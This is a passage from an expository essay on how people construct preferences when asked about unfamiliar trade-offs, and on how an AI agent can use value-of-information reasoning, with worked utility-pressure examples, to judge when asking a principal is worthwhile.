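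The agent first asks: "Pumping at cheaper hours would save money, but some hilltop homes would have weaker pressure on some nights. Which matters more?" The manager reads about the saving and thinks of reasons it would be useful, starting with the overspent budget, then the leaking main and the complaints about prices. When the manager turns to the homes, interference from these reasons has made the competing ones harder to recall, and the manager remembers only the letters. Having recalled three reasons for the saving and one against it, the manager replies that the saving matters more.

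Now suppose the agent had asked: "Some hilltop homes would have weaker pressure on some nights if we pumped at cheaper hours, but it would save money. Which matters more?" The manager starts with the homes and remembers the letters, the reorganisation and the tenant. When the manager then looks for reasons to save money, only the overspent budget comes to mind, and the manager replies that pressure matters more. The facts and the manager's stored memories are the same in both cases.

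If the agent asked why, the person would give honest and sensible reasons in either case. The agent could not tell from those reasons that the person had not thought of two other considerations.

The two versions are unlikely to have equal and opposite effects. Weber and Johnson suggest that people store knowledge about money differently from knowledge about goods. Most people can quickly say what a can of Diet Coke costs, but struggle to name something that costs exactly $2.95. In experiments on buying and selling mugs, people made many remarks about the mug and hardly ever mentioned what else they could do with the money. Some of this evidence comes from introspection and pilot tests. If Weber and Johnson are right, the manager will find it easier to picture a tenant without a shower than to think of uses for a sum of money, so pressure has an advantage whichever side the agent mentions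 first.

The example also assumes that the manager has no earlier decision to remember. If the utility had already decided to protect pressure on the hill, the first query would probably bring up that decision, and the order of the question would hardly matter. Weber and Johnson count previous preferences among the things people retrieve when they decide, so on their view people construct a preference each time but can build it partly from earlier ones.

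### Weights that move towards the choice

Query theory describes what comes to mind, but the manager still has to decide how much each consideration counts. The classical theory of choices between options with several attributes gives an option x the score

U(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x),

where vᵢ(x) is how desirable the option is on attribute i, and wᵢ is the weight, or importance, of that attribute. The person picks the option with the highest score. The theory takes the weights and values as given, so the scores determine the choice and the choice has no influence on the scores.

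In the constraint satisfaction model, considerations and options influence each other. They form a network in which items that fit together strengthen each other and weaken their rivals. A slight lean towards an option adds weight to the considerations in its favour, which strengthens the lean, and this repeats until the network settles.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the manager starts by giving pressure 52 points out of 100 and the saving 48, and each round of thought moves half of the current difference from the saving to pressure. The first round moves two points, which makes it 54 to 46. The next two rounds make it 58 to 42 and then 66 to 34. The manager began almost undecided and now gives pressure nearly twice as much weight as the saving, without having learned anything new.

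In experiments, the weights move much less than this. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), asked 80 students to rate job features, such as a private office or a long commute, and to say how important each kind of feature was. The students then chose between two imaginary job offers and rated everything again. Splendor offered a private office and a short commute, while Bonnie's Best offered a higher salary and more holiday. The researchers also varied which company was in a lively part of town and which was in a dull industrial area.

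Location largely decided the choice: 92% of students chose Splendor when it was in the better area, and 72% chose Bonnie's Best when it was. Students who chose Splendor also rated private offices and short commutes more favourably than before, while the ratings of those who chose Bonnie's Best moved the other way. Importance ratings shifted the same way for every attribute except salary. A pleasant neighbourhood is a good reason to take a job, but it doesn't change how bad it is to work in a cubicle.

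To test whether people were simply justifying a choice they had already made, Simon and colleagues told another 80 students to delay their decision because one of the companies might be about to close its new jobs. The students rated the features while they waited, and only afterwards said which way they were leaning. On a scale from −1 to 1, the ratings of those who eventually chose Bonnie's Best favoured that job by 0.07 at the start, 0.22 while they waited and 0.27 after they decided, so three quarters of the shift came before the decision. Students who chose Splendor moved less, and mostly after the decision, so the evidence for an early shift comes mainly from the Bonnie's Best group.

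Both groups had favoured their eventual choice from the start, on average. Deliberation exaggerated their preferences but did not reverse them.

Part of the shift could be an illusion, as in the older studies that Chen criticised, if the first ratings were imprecise and the choice revealed an existing liking. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* considers this objection and concludes that it cannot account for the paper's findings. The objection also applies only weakly to the experiment with the two neighbourhoods, because location, which Simon and colleagues controlled, accounted for most of the choices.

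### Whether the answer lasts a week

If deliberation changes what people care about, an agent needs to know how long the change lasts. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the job experiment with 28 students and asked for the ratings again a week later. They combined the desirability ratings into a score for how strongly they favoured the chosen job. The score rose from 0.41 before the offers to 0.95 at the decision, then fell to 0.10 a week later, which was not significantly different from the start.

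The importance ratings, which ran from 0 to 8, tell a less tidy story:

| Average importance | Before the offers | At the decision | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes favouring the chosen job | 5.70 | 5.90 | 5.16 |
| Attributes counting against it | 5.70 | 4.57 | 4.75 |
| Difference | 0.00 | 1.33 | 0.41 |

Students still gave the inconvenient attributes less weight than they had at first, and the small recovery from 4.57 to 4.75 was not statistically significant. But a trade-off depends on the relative weights, and more than two thirds of the difference had disappeared. Averages from only 28 students are too imprecise to show whether the rest was a lasting change.

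Simon and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure how fast the effect fades. In it, 82 students made two job choices and rated the features again 10 to 15 minutes later. The desirability ratings had returned to their starting level in three of the four groups of choosers. In the largest group, who took the better-paid job at Bonnie's Best in the first choice, ratings still leaned heavily towards that job. Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. They argue that even this shift fades within a week, but base this on the 28 students in the other experiment.

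The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the shifts in ratings. Before the choice and after the delay, students rated working in a cubicle in general, but when making the choice they rated working in one "at Bonnie's Best". A cubicle might seem more bearable when it comes with a good salary, so ratings could rise and fall without any change in what people value. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, because all the attributes shifted in the predicted direction.

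The results suggest that the manager would be less convinced next week but would still lean the same way, because deliberation had only strengthened an existing lean. If that initial lean was very slight, a different wording next week could change the answer. The experiments don't test this directly, because students never faced the same choice again after the delay.

The manager's situation also differs in two ways that Simon and colleagues expect to matter. The students were weighing fairly familiar things, whereas people facing unfamiliar choices, as the manager is, probably learn something that lasts. The students' decision was also over for good, because the companies had withdrawn the offers. The manager can reconsider the decision, or defend it again, every night the utility runs its pumps.

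Simply being asked a question can have lasting effects. Weber and Johnson cite marketing research in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. However, asking about an intention may prompt people to make a plan, which is different from changing how they weigh two values.

### Choosing a rule to suit the task

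Both accounts so far assume that people gather considerations and weigh them. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued that people often use a simpler rule, and that they choose the rule by balancing the accuracy they want against the effort it takes.

They measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a figure or adding two numbers. Suppose the agent offers two pumping schedules that differ in cost, pressure, wear on the pumps and carbon emissions. To weigh all four attributes, a manager who already knows how important each one is has to read eight figures, multiply each by a weight, do six additions and compare two totals, a total of 23 steps. A manager who looks only at the most important attribute reads two figures and compares them, which takes three steps. This shortcut is a *lexicographic rule*, named after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters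 only when the first letters are the same.

In computer simulations that Payne, Bettman and Johnson published in 1988, no decision rule was best in every situation. Under tight time limits, rules that began with the most important attribute did better than weighing every attribute of every option, which often could not be finished in time. The researchers also had people choose between gambles on a computer that recorded which information they looked at. People in a hurry worked faster and looked at less of the information. Under severe time pressure, they also switched to comparing the options one attribute at a time. A manager who answers between two meetings has good reason to do the same.

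The form of the question also affects which rule people use. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explained their road-safety results by saying that the *prominent attribute*, the one people consider more important, carries more weight when people choose than when they fill in a missing figure. Someone choosing between the programmes can do so just by deciding that lives come before money, but someone filling in a missing cost has to say how much money the extra lives are worth.

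The question "Which matters more, the saving or the pressure?" encourages the same shortcut. A manager who believes that a utility should put service before money can answer it without considering how large the saving is or how far the pressure would fall. Even if the principle is good, an answer based on it doesn't show how much pressure the manager would give up for a given saving.

### Where the accounts disagree

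All three accounts can be partly true, since a manager can recall an unbalanced set of reasons, exaggerate their importance and then apply a simple rule. But they lead to different predictions about what would change the manager's reply.

Changing the size of the saving is the clearest test. A manager who always puts service first will give the same answer if the saving doubles. On the other two accounts, a larger saving counts for more, so a large enough increase should change the answer. But giving the same answer doesn't prove that the manager used a shortcut, because someone with a firm and carefully considered view might also refuse the larger saving.

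If query theory is right, mentioning the homes before the saving should change some replies. The order should make no difference to a manager who gives priority to service, because service is the prominent attribute wherever it appears in the sentence. Under constraint satisfaction, the order could matter when the manager starts out nearly undecided, since a small early advantage can then grow.

Only constraint satisfaction was built to explain why a better neighbourhood makes a cubicle more tolerable. Strategy choice doesn't explain why people would revise their opinion of an attribute they could have ignored. Query theory can also explain the effect, because an early preference for one option may make points in its favour easier to recall. Weber and Johnson use this idea to explain other experiments in which people favour an early front-runner. Constraint satisfaction and query theory are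 therefore hard to distinguish using ratings alone.

The accounts differ more over delay. According to query theory, a pause between considering the reasons and giving the answer should weaken the advantage of the side considered first, and Hoch's results suggest that it may even reverse it. Constraint satisfaction predicts that the manager's enthusiasm will fade after the decision but the original lean will remain. For a manager who relied on a rule, a week's delay matters less than how busy they are when the question comes back. They might weigh everything and change their mind if they have a free afternoon, but they would probably use the same rule and give the same reply if asked between two meetings.

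## When do people have a settled preference to report?

Few decision researchers think that people make up every preference on the spot. Most people know whether they take milk in their coffee, and a manager who decided two winters ago to keep up the pressure on the hill can say so. Researchers disagree about how many questions people can answer this readily, and about what has happened when someone who had no answer at first later gives a consistent one.

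### From ready answers to basic values

Baruch Fischhoff described a range of possible positions in 1991. At one end, people have *articulated values*: they have an answer ready for almost any question, and an interviewer only has to ask clearly. At the other end, they have only *basic values*, such as thrift or fairness, and must derive an answer to each specific question unless trial and error and long thought have already given them one. In between are *partial perspectives*. For example, the manager might be quite sure that no home should ever have dry taps and that customers should not pay for waste, yet have no view on how many weak nights a given saving is worth.

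Fischhoff also listed conditions that favour articulated values. The issue should be familiar, matter to the people answering, and have been discussed publicly without much controversy. Its consequences should be few, similar in kind, fairly certain and known from experience. It helps if people don't have to answer in two conflicting roles, such as customer and taxpayer, and if the question is asked on its own, in a familiar form, and bears directly on something they will do. When only some of these conditions hold, people are likely to have a partial perspective, and when hardly any hold, they have to reason from basic values.

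*Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (Fischhoff, 2005) breaks an evaluation into four steps: specifying the question, understanding its terms, working out a value for that question from more general ones, and expressing it publicly. Someone with an articulated value can skip the third step. So if people fully understand a question and still struggle to answer it, their difficulty is evidence against their having had an answer already.

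Fischhoff found this kind of difficulty in some of his own research. *Eliciting Environmental Values: A Constructivist Approach* (Fischhoff, 1997) describes asking citizens about an energy tax proposed early in the Clinton administration and about cleaning up a river. They took part willingly and asked sensible questions about the analyses they received. They understood in general that a limited budget restricts how much people can give to environmental causes, but had difficulty applying this to specific cases. This fits the basic-values position well, at least for public goods that people don't buy in shops.

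People may not have articulated values about everything they buy in shops. Bilovich (2018) describes preferences that people cannot reach by introspection, even for familiar products.

### Do people discover their preferences or make them?

Charles Plott, who had set out with David Grether to discredit the reversals between choices and prices, later defended the idea of stable preferences in another way. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis* (1996), people have underlying preferences but at first don't know them well enough to act on them. They learn what they want through practice and feedback, and their choices become stable.

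The fall in reversals in Grether and Cox's market experiments fits this hypothesis, but it also fits the view that people form new preferences as they trade. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden designed an experiment in 2003 to separate the two explanations. If traders are discovering what a good is worth to them, other people's prices should have little effect on their bids, but if prices are shaping their preferences, their bids should drift towards the last price they saw. The researchers found signs of this drift.

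The most direct test would give people different starting figures. A coin toss could assign each of a hundred utility managers to one of two groups. One group would first consider whether ten weak nights a year would be acceptable for a saving of £20,000, and the other would consider the same question for £60,000. Both groups would then spend several years setting schedules and seeing the consequences. If the managers are discovering preferences they already had, the two groups should gradually come to ask for about the same saving on average. If the first figure helped to create their preferences, the groups could keep asking for different savings, even if each group became perfectly consistent.

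No one has run that experiment on managers. The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Ariely and colleagues on the influence of arbitrary numbers. That influence can survive experience and trading, though it may often be small. Still, there is much better evidence that practice makes people consistent than that it leads them to the same preferences wherever they started.

In 2008, Itamar Simonson went further than Plott and argued that some preferences are *inherent*. A person is disposed to like or dislike a thing before ever encountering it, and the disposition lies dormant until experience brings it out. Coriander, for example, tastes of soap to some people, partly for genetic reasons, and they will dislike it however the waiter describes the dish. Experiments on constructed preferences are poorly suited to detecting such dispositions because they usually offer options of similar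 value, where a small push can change the choice.

A dormant preference, which appears only once a person has tried something, looks from outside just like a preference that trying it created. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, give an example that fits poorly with the idea of inherent preferences. Most people find their first sip of beer foul. Many start with lighter, sweeter beers and come to prefer bitter ones, so experience changes their ideal rather than just bringing them closer to it. A defender of Simonson could reply that these people were always disposed to like bitter beer *after some practice*, but then almost any change of taste would count as revealing an inherent preference.

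Inherent preferences are also most plausible where the person will experience the result. *Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* (1999) follows the organisation theorist James March in holding that people discover their values best by choosing and experimenting, and warns that formal analysis can be unhelpful to someone who can't picture what a choice would be like. The utility's manager doesn't live on the hill and won't experience the low water pressure, so an inherent preference could hardly settle how much of other people's money to spend on improving it.

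### What hard choices do

Hoeffler and Ariely think that newcomers to a subject mostly construct their preferences and that experienced people mostly don't. They wanted to know which kinds of experience make the difference.

In their first study, 84 students judged annoying noises, which Hoeffler and Ariely chose because nobody would have a settled preference among them. Each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points, which counted towards the student's pay. Louder noises tended to be shorter and to earn more. The students began with 20 trials of one of four kinds:

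- Some only read descriptions of the noises.
- Some read the descriptions and then heard the noises.
- Some made easy choices, such as 0.15 or 0.13 points for the same noise, and heard the one they chose.
- Some made hard choices, such as 0.15 points for six seconds at loudness 6 or 0.40 points for six seconds at loudness 7, and heard the one they chose.

All the students then made 45 choices between pairs of ten new noises, showing each time how sure they were, and then divided 100 points among the ten by how much they liked each one. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a *violation* whenever a student chose one noise over another but later gave it fewer points. Research on preference reversals shows that choices and ratings often conflict, so the question was whether the conflict would shrink.

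Among students who had heard the noises without choosing, violations fell from 35% in the first nine of the 45 choices to 21% in the last nine. The decline was statistically significant in every group except the one that had already made hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the hard choices had stabilised that group's preferences before the 45 choices began. This is possible, but the evidence that hard choices work better than easy ones is weak, because the total number of violations did not differ significantly in any of their planned comparisons.

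They found a clearer difference in how sure the students felt. Those who had made easy choices were the surest of their preferences, and those who had made hard choices were the least sure. Students who had heard the noises without choosing started out confident and became less so as they met real trade-offs. An agent should therefore be careful about taking confidence as a sign of a settled view. A manager who has approved a dozen schedules that saved money may feel well practised when the next question arrives, even though none of those schedules required a trade-off.

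The second study tested whether a single choice makes people more certain about how much each attribute matters. Half of 182 students chose between two products, such as bicycles or microwave ovens, while the others only read about them. Both groups then rated the importance of each attribute and marked a range around the rating to show how uncertain they were. Those who had chosen marked narrower ranges, but the difference was only marginally significant. The students also rated importance for the average student rather than for themselves, so the result is a weak guide to anyone's own preferences.

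In the third study, 39 students used their own preferences to make 12 choices, each from a set of three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens that had appeared. As they went along, they chose faster and became surer how much price, capacity and power mattered to them. They failed to choose the oven they later rated highest in 60% of choices in the first half and still did so in 49% in the second. Choosing at random would miss that oven about two thirds of the time, so the early choices were only slightly better than chance.

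Timing could explain part of the improvement. The students rated the ovens last, so their later choices were closer in time to the ratings. Even if their preferences drifted from minute to minute and never settled, the later choices would still match the ratings better than the early ones. Asking the students to rate the ovens again a month later would have helped to rule this out.

Hoeffler and Ariely's results reasonably support the idea that people who repeatedly make real trade-offs become more consistent, at least within a session. The studies cannot show whether the students discovered preferences they already had or formed new ones, because nobody varied the students' starting points.

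### When the question carries information

People whose answers change with the wording of a question appear to have no settled preference to report, and many researchers also call them irrational. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, accept that people construct preferences but think they are often wrongly called irrational for it. No principle of rationality requires a person to have already valued every possible object, and someone who hasn't can still construct a value sensibly. If the way a choice is presented reveals something about the options, it is sensible to take that into account.

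A speaker's wording can reveal what the speaker knows or thinks. People are more likely to call a container "half empty" if it used to be full. People describing a new medical treatment are more likely to give its survival rate than its death rate if it does better than the old treatment. A patient who hears "90% survive" can therefore reasonably infer that the treatment is good. McKenzie and colleagues report that people draw such inferences, and that wording has less effect when experimenters block the inferences. Defaults carry information too. When participants imagined setting their state's policy on organ donation, those who favoured donation were much more likely to make it the default, and other participants correctly took a default as a recommendation.

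Even the set of options can be informative. In one experiment, participants set salaries for programmers who would use a fictitious language called YT. Candidate A had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 YT programs, while candidate B had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. People who saw only one candidate offered A more than B, but people who saw both offered B more. Nobody knows how many YT programs is a lot, and seeing both candidates gives some idea, so the apparent reversal of preference could reflect a difference in beliefs. Sher and McKenzie asked participants what range of experience they expected among the applicants, then gave these estimates to new participants who each judged a single candidate. The salaries they set showed the same reversal, so the difference in beliefs was enough to produce it.

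In some cases, sensible inferences can even lead people in a circle. McKenzie and colleagues describe three sound systems with invented attributes, on each of which a higher number is better:

| | Harmonic range | Sound depth | Acoustic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 17 | 3.4 |
| B | 26 | 12 | 2.0 |
| C | 16 | 29 | 1.4 |

System A beats system B on depth and power, B beats C on range and power, and C beats A on range and depth. A shopper who sees only two systems at a time, forgets earlier pairs and doesn't know whether a depth of 17 is high can do little better than pick the one that wins on two of the three attributes. That shopper chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. In an experiment with these systems, a third of participants made choices that no single set of transitive preferences could explain.

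McKenzie and colleagues propose testing rationality by whether the change in a person's preferences matches the change in what the person has reason to believe, rather than by whether the person gives the same answer under every wording. Many well-known effects pass this test, some only partly. When adding a third product to a shop's range changed which of the first two people chose, their inferences about the market explained most but not all of the change. The account also explains little about the gambles, where the odds and payoffs were printed in full, or about prices that follow a Social Security number, which is unrelated to the quality of a wine.

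Suppose an AI agent has been adjusting pump speeds and valve timings for months without consulting anyone, and then asks about the pressure on the hill. The manager can reasonably infer that the agent has found something serious, and may give pressure more weight before thinking about any of the tenants. If the agent asks only when a lot is at stake, the manager has responded well to good evidence. But if it asks about every trade-off its instructions leave open, even small ones, the same reasonable inference misleads the manager. The agent then records "pressure" as the manager's preference, though the answer partly reflects what the manager took to be the agent's opinion.

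McKenzie and colleagues' evidence concerns human speakers and policymakers. People may read more or less into the wording of software, but they are likely to read something into it. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick write in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* that people who face a stylised question fill in details to make it real enough to answer.

People rely less on such hints when they already know the subject. A patient who knows that the usual treatment saves 85% of patients will not care much whether the new one is described as having "80% survival" or "20% mortality". Likewise, a manager who knows how much the pressure on the hill varies in an ordinary week can judge the proposed drop against that variation, and learns little from the agent's decision to ask about it.

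### What a new trade-off lacks

People are more likely to have a settled view to report when the choice is familiar, they have made it repeatedly and received feedback, and few of their values conflict. The manager knows pumps and budgets from years of experience but has never exchanged pressure for money, so this choice is unfamiliar. Someone can know both sides of a trade-off without knowing how much of one to give up for the other, as the students discovered when they had heard the noises but never had to choose between them.

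Repetition is also missing, because although the pumps run every night, the manager is considering this choice for the first time. The manager has had no feedback either, and future feedback may be lopsided. Residents with weak showers write angry letters, but hardly anyone thanks a utility for a slightly smaller bill. After a few years of such letters, the manager could come to firmly prefer pressure, largely because of who complains.

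A trade-off involves at least two conflicting values by definition, and experience may not reconcile them. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that when economists and psychologists began to express everything as *utility*, a single scale of how much people value things, they did not solve the problem of comparing things with no common measure. Walasek and Brown see this problem in everyday choices, so it can persist however much practice people have.

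A trade-off that an agent has only just raised therefore usually lacks all four features. But an unfamiliar choice can closely resemble an old one, and a manager who spent ten years balancing cost against water pressure at another utility may be able to answer almost immediately. People can also have firm limits on matters they have never weighed in detail. The manager probably already knows whether any saving would justify dry taps, but will probably have to construct an answer if the agent asks how large a saving would justify weak showers.

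## How much does an answer made on the spot tell an AI?

An agent that expects the manager to construct an answer on the spot still has to decide whether to ask. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have measured an answer's value by how much it improves the decision that follows, and some AI systems now use this measure to choose between asking and acting. The measure can account for unreliable answers, but only if the agent knows roughly how unreliable they are.

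### Putting a value on a question

The *value of information* is the expected gain from getting an answer before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Value of Information* to decide when an AI agent should interrupt its user.

Their agent doesn't know what the user really wants. Let θ (theta) stand for one possible set of preferences, and b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it. U(θ, a) is the *utility* of taking action a if θ is true, meaning how good the result would be for the user. The expected utility of an action is its average utility over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

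EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

An agent that acts straight away takes the action with the highest expected utility. Call that highest figure V(b). If the agent first asks a question q, it may hear any of several answers y, and each would change its probabilities from b to a new set, b′. It expects to hear answer y with probability p(y | q, b). The value of the question is then

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b′) − V(b).

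The sum is the value the agent can expect if it hears an answer and then takes the best action given that answer, and V(b) is the value it can expect without asking. The agent also subtracts c, the time and effort the question takes from the user. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts without asking if no question has a net value above zero.

Suppose the pumping plan that matches the manager's considered view is worth 100 and the other plan is worth 0. Before asking, the agent believes there is a 0.6 probability that the manager's considered view favours even pressure. If it acts now, it keeps the present schedule, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 = 60. If the manager's answer were certain to match the considered view, the agent would get 100 whichever plan the manager named. The question would then be worth 100 − 60 = 40, so the agent should ask if interrupting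 the manager would lose less than 40 in utility.

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. If the agent would keep the current schedule after either reply, the question is worth nothing, however much it would learn about the manager.

### Two systems that price their questions

In Dong and colleagues' system, a language model estimates how likely each possible preference is, predicts how a user with that preference would reply, and re-estimates those probabilities for each imagined reply. The researchers tested the system on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with simpler methods, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. It matched or beat the best-tuned of these methods in 18 of 20 combinations of conditions.

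The scores below come from a test in which the model Gemini 2.5 Flash had to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or one of 15 diseases, for 10 points.

| Cost of each question | Value-of-information agent | Best-tuned simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

This is a demanding comparison, because Dong and colleagues picked the best simpler method separately for each cost. Still, at the highest cost the agent would have done better to ask nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities shouldn't lose on average by following the rule, since it asks only when the answer's expected value exceeds the question's cost. The model's estimates of how much it would learn were probably too high. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes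 were ten times as high.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents REVOIR, a system that also allows for users who correct the assistant after it acts. If the manager can reverse a bad schedule with one message, acting is another way to get information and may be less burdensome than asking. REVOIR uses a language model to list what the user might mean and score how well each possibility fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to a question and to an action, and chooses the option with the higher net expected value.

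One test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A small Llama model that answered directly scored 0.495 out of 1. With REVOIR, it scored 0.537 when it asked roughly two questions per conversation and 0.553 when it asked between five and six. A variant that tried only to reduce its uncertainty asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. When users could correct the answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and scored up to 0.57. These gains are modest. A method that generated 20 candidate replies at every step scored 0.564 without corrections, though it processed more than three times as much text.

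REVOIR did better in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant had to cook for people with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. Given some example users, it satisfied between 56% and 59% of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

Both systems assume that the user's intent is fixed before the conversation starts and that the user can report it. In Dong and colleagues' flight test, each user has a hidden formula for scoring flights. Their shopping test removes details from complete requests, so there is always a right product to find. The instructions for REVOIR's simulated user include the words "know exactly what you meant". The researchers also told the human annotators who checked this simulator what they were supposed to have meant. The annotators then judged whether logged answers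 would have satisfied them, and agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases.

REVOIR also coped well with inattentive users, who sometimes gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which shows that it can handle a missing answer. A constructed answer is harder because it is relevant and sincere, and the agent can't tell that a different wording of the question would have reversed it.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tested a related method on real people. They trained an assistant by rewarding it for recovering details that a simulated user had left out of a request. In their study, 76 participants described a photograph so that the assistant could recreate it with an image generator. Participants got closer to the photograph with the trained assistant than with the untrained version, and answered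 an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9. They could see the photograph throughout, so they could look there for the answer to each question. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people often delegate tasks when their preferences are uncertain or changing, and that such cases need further experiments.

### What an unreliable answer adds

The formula can account for wrong answers, because an agent calculates p(y | q, b) from how a user with each possible preference would reply, and it can include the chance that the reply is wrong. Let r be the *reliability* of the manager's answer, the probability that it matches the manager's considered view. Assume for now that r is the same whichever plan that view favours.

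If reliability is 0.7, a manager whose considered view favours pressure says "pressure" 70% of the time. The considered view favours pressure with probability 0.6, so this case contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. It favours the saving with probability 0.4, and the manager then says "pressure" by mistake 30% of the time, which contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The agent therefore hears "pressure" with probability 0.54, and pressure is then right with probability 0.42 / 0.54, or 0.78. Similarly, the agent hears "saving" with probability 0.46, and the saving is then right with probability 0.61.

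Whichever plan the manager names is more likely to match their considered view, so the agent should follow the answer. It will then match that view 70% of the time, for an expected value of 70, which is 10 more than the 60 it could expect without asking. An answer with a reliability of 0.95 would add 35.

The manager's answer is worth having only if it is more reliable than the guess the agent could already make. An answer of reliability 0.6 doesn't help the agent choose. If the manager says "saving", the agent is left with even odds, so switching is no better than keeping the present schedule. If the reliability is a little lower, the agent should keep the present schedule whatever the manager says. Below 0.4, the manager would be wrong often enough that the agent could gain by doing the opposite, but there is no reason to expect that here.

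Agents often have a third option. Suppose this agent can try the cheaper schedule for two weeks, record the pressure on the hill, and switch back if necessary. The trial takes some effort but avoids a lasting mistake, so it is worth 80 whichever plan the manager would favour on reflection. The agent can get that 80 without asking anyone, so it should commit to a plan only if it is more than 80% sure that the manager would favour it on reflection.

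If the manager's answer has a reliability of 0.95, the agent becomes 97% sure of pressure or 93% sure of the saving, depending on the answer. It commits in both cases, for an expected value of 95, which is 15 more than it would get without asking. If the reliability is 0.7, the agent becomes only 78% or 61% sure, so it runs the trial whatever the manager said, and the question adds nothing.

An answer of "pressure" starts to matter when it makes the agent exactly 80% sure:

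0.6r / (0.6r + 0.4(1 − r)) = 0.8, which gives r ≈ 0.73.

An answer of "saving" must be about 0.86 reliable for the agent to act on it without running the trial, because the agent thought the saving less likely to begin with. If reliability falls between this figure and the lower one for the other answer, the agent should run the trial after hearing "saving" but act on the other answer without one.

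| Reliability of the answer | Gain if the agent must pick a plan | Gain if it can also run a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the agent knows how reliable the answer is. An agent that treats a 0.7 answer as fully reliable will skip the trial and do whatever the manager says. It expects to get 100 this way, so it values the question at 20 and will interrupt the manager to ask it. But its actual expected result is 70, less than the 80 it would have got by running the trial without asking.

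This loss doesn't contradict the well-known result that information never lowers the expected value of the best decision. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proves that result in an appendix, and the proof requires the agent to update its probabilities correctly. If it does, its probabilities after the possible answers, weighted by how often it hears each one, average out to its probability before asking. An agent that knows the answer has a reliability of 0.7 raises its probability for pressure to 0.78 after "pressure" and lowers it to 0.39 after "saving". It hears these answers 54% and 46% of the time, so the average is 0.6, the same as before asking. An agent that believes every answer goes to 1 or 0, which averages 0.54. The loss comes from the agent's mistake about what kind of answer it was getting, and the manager didn't mislead it by being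 unsure.

### Why asking again may not help

If one answer is unreliable, the agent could ask twice. Suppose the manager says "pressure" both times, and the errors are independent, meaning that being wrong once doesn't make the manager more likely to be wrong again. The probability that pressure is right and the manager says it twice is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294. The probability that pressure is wrong and the manager still says it twice is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036. The agent can now be 0.294 / 0.330, or 89%, sure of pressure, which is enough to skip the trial.

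Planning to ask twice helps here, even though asking only once does not. The agent keeps the present schedule permanently if it hears "pressure" both times, and otherwise runs the trial. This raises its expected value from 80 to 83. REVOIR would miss this gain because it looks only one question ahead, a limit its designers acknowledge.

But the second answer may simply repeat the first. The manager might remember what they said five minutes ago and want to be consistent, or might think of the same two considerations again. In that case the second "pressure" was bound to follow the first, so the agent is still only 78% sure. If it treats the repetition as new evidence, it will calculate 89%, skip the trial and get an expected 78. The choice-blindness experiments suggest this is a real danger, because many people stuck to a choice they only believed they had made.

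*Random error* varies from one occasion to the next. The manager might misread a word or be distracted, but such mistakes tend to cancel out if the agent asks on several separate days. Error caused by the frame recurs as long as the frame stays the same. If mentioning the saving first makes the manager think of the overspent budget, it will probably do so again next week. Asking a hundred times in the same words would measure very precisely how the manager responds to those words. For the same reason, researchers who test the consistency of people's ratings of AI outputs by repeating a question unchanged can detect random error but not an error that the question produces every time.

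When a question's frame pushes people towards one answer, an answer that goes against the push deserves more weight than one that goes along with it. Suppose the wording pushes people towards pressure. If the manager's considered view favours pressure, the manager says "pressure" 90% of the time. If it favours the saving, the manager still says "pressure" 60% of the time. The overall reliability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, as before. But "pressure" now makes the agent only 69% sure, down from 78%, while "saving" makes it 73% sure, up from 61%.

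In the extreme case, the wording completely determines the answer. A manager with either considered view would answer "pressure" to this wording, so hearing "pressure" leaves the agent at 0.6, where it began. The question is worth nothing even if the manager sounds certain and gives the same answer every time. To find out whether this is happening, the agent has to change the wording. If the manager then changes sides, the agent knows that the first answer was weak evidence of a considered view.

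An agent can do all this only if it knows which way a question biases the answer and by how much. In most real cases it will have to guess, so the calculations are more useful for showing what depends on the guess. In the trial example, the agent needs to know only whether the answer's reliability is above or below about 0.73. If it has no good reason to think the answer is that reliable, it can run the trial without asking which plan the principal prefers.

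### People who are still learning what they want

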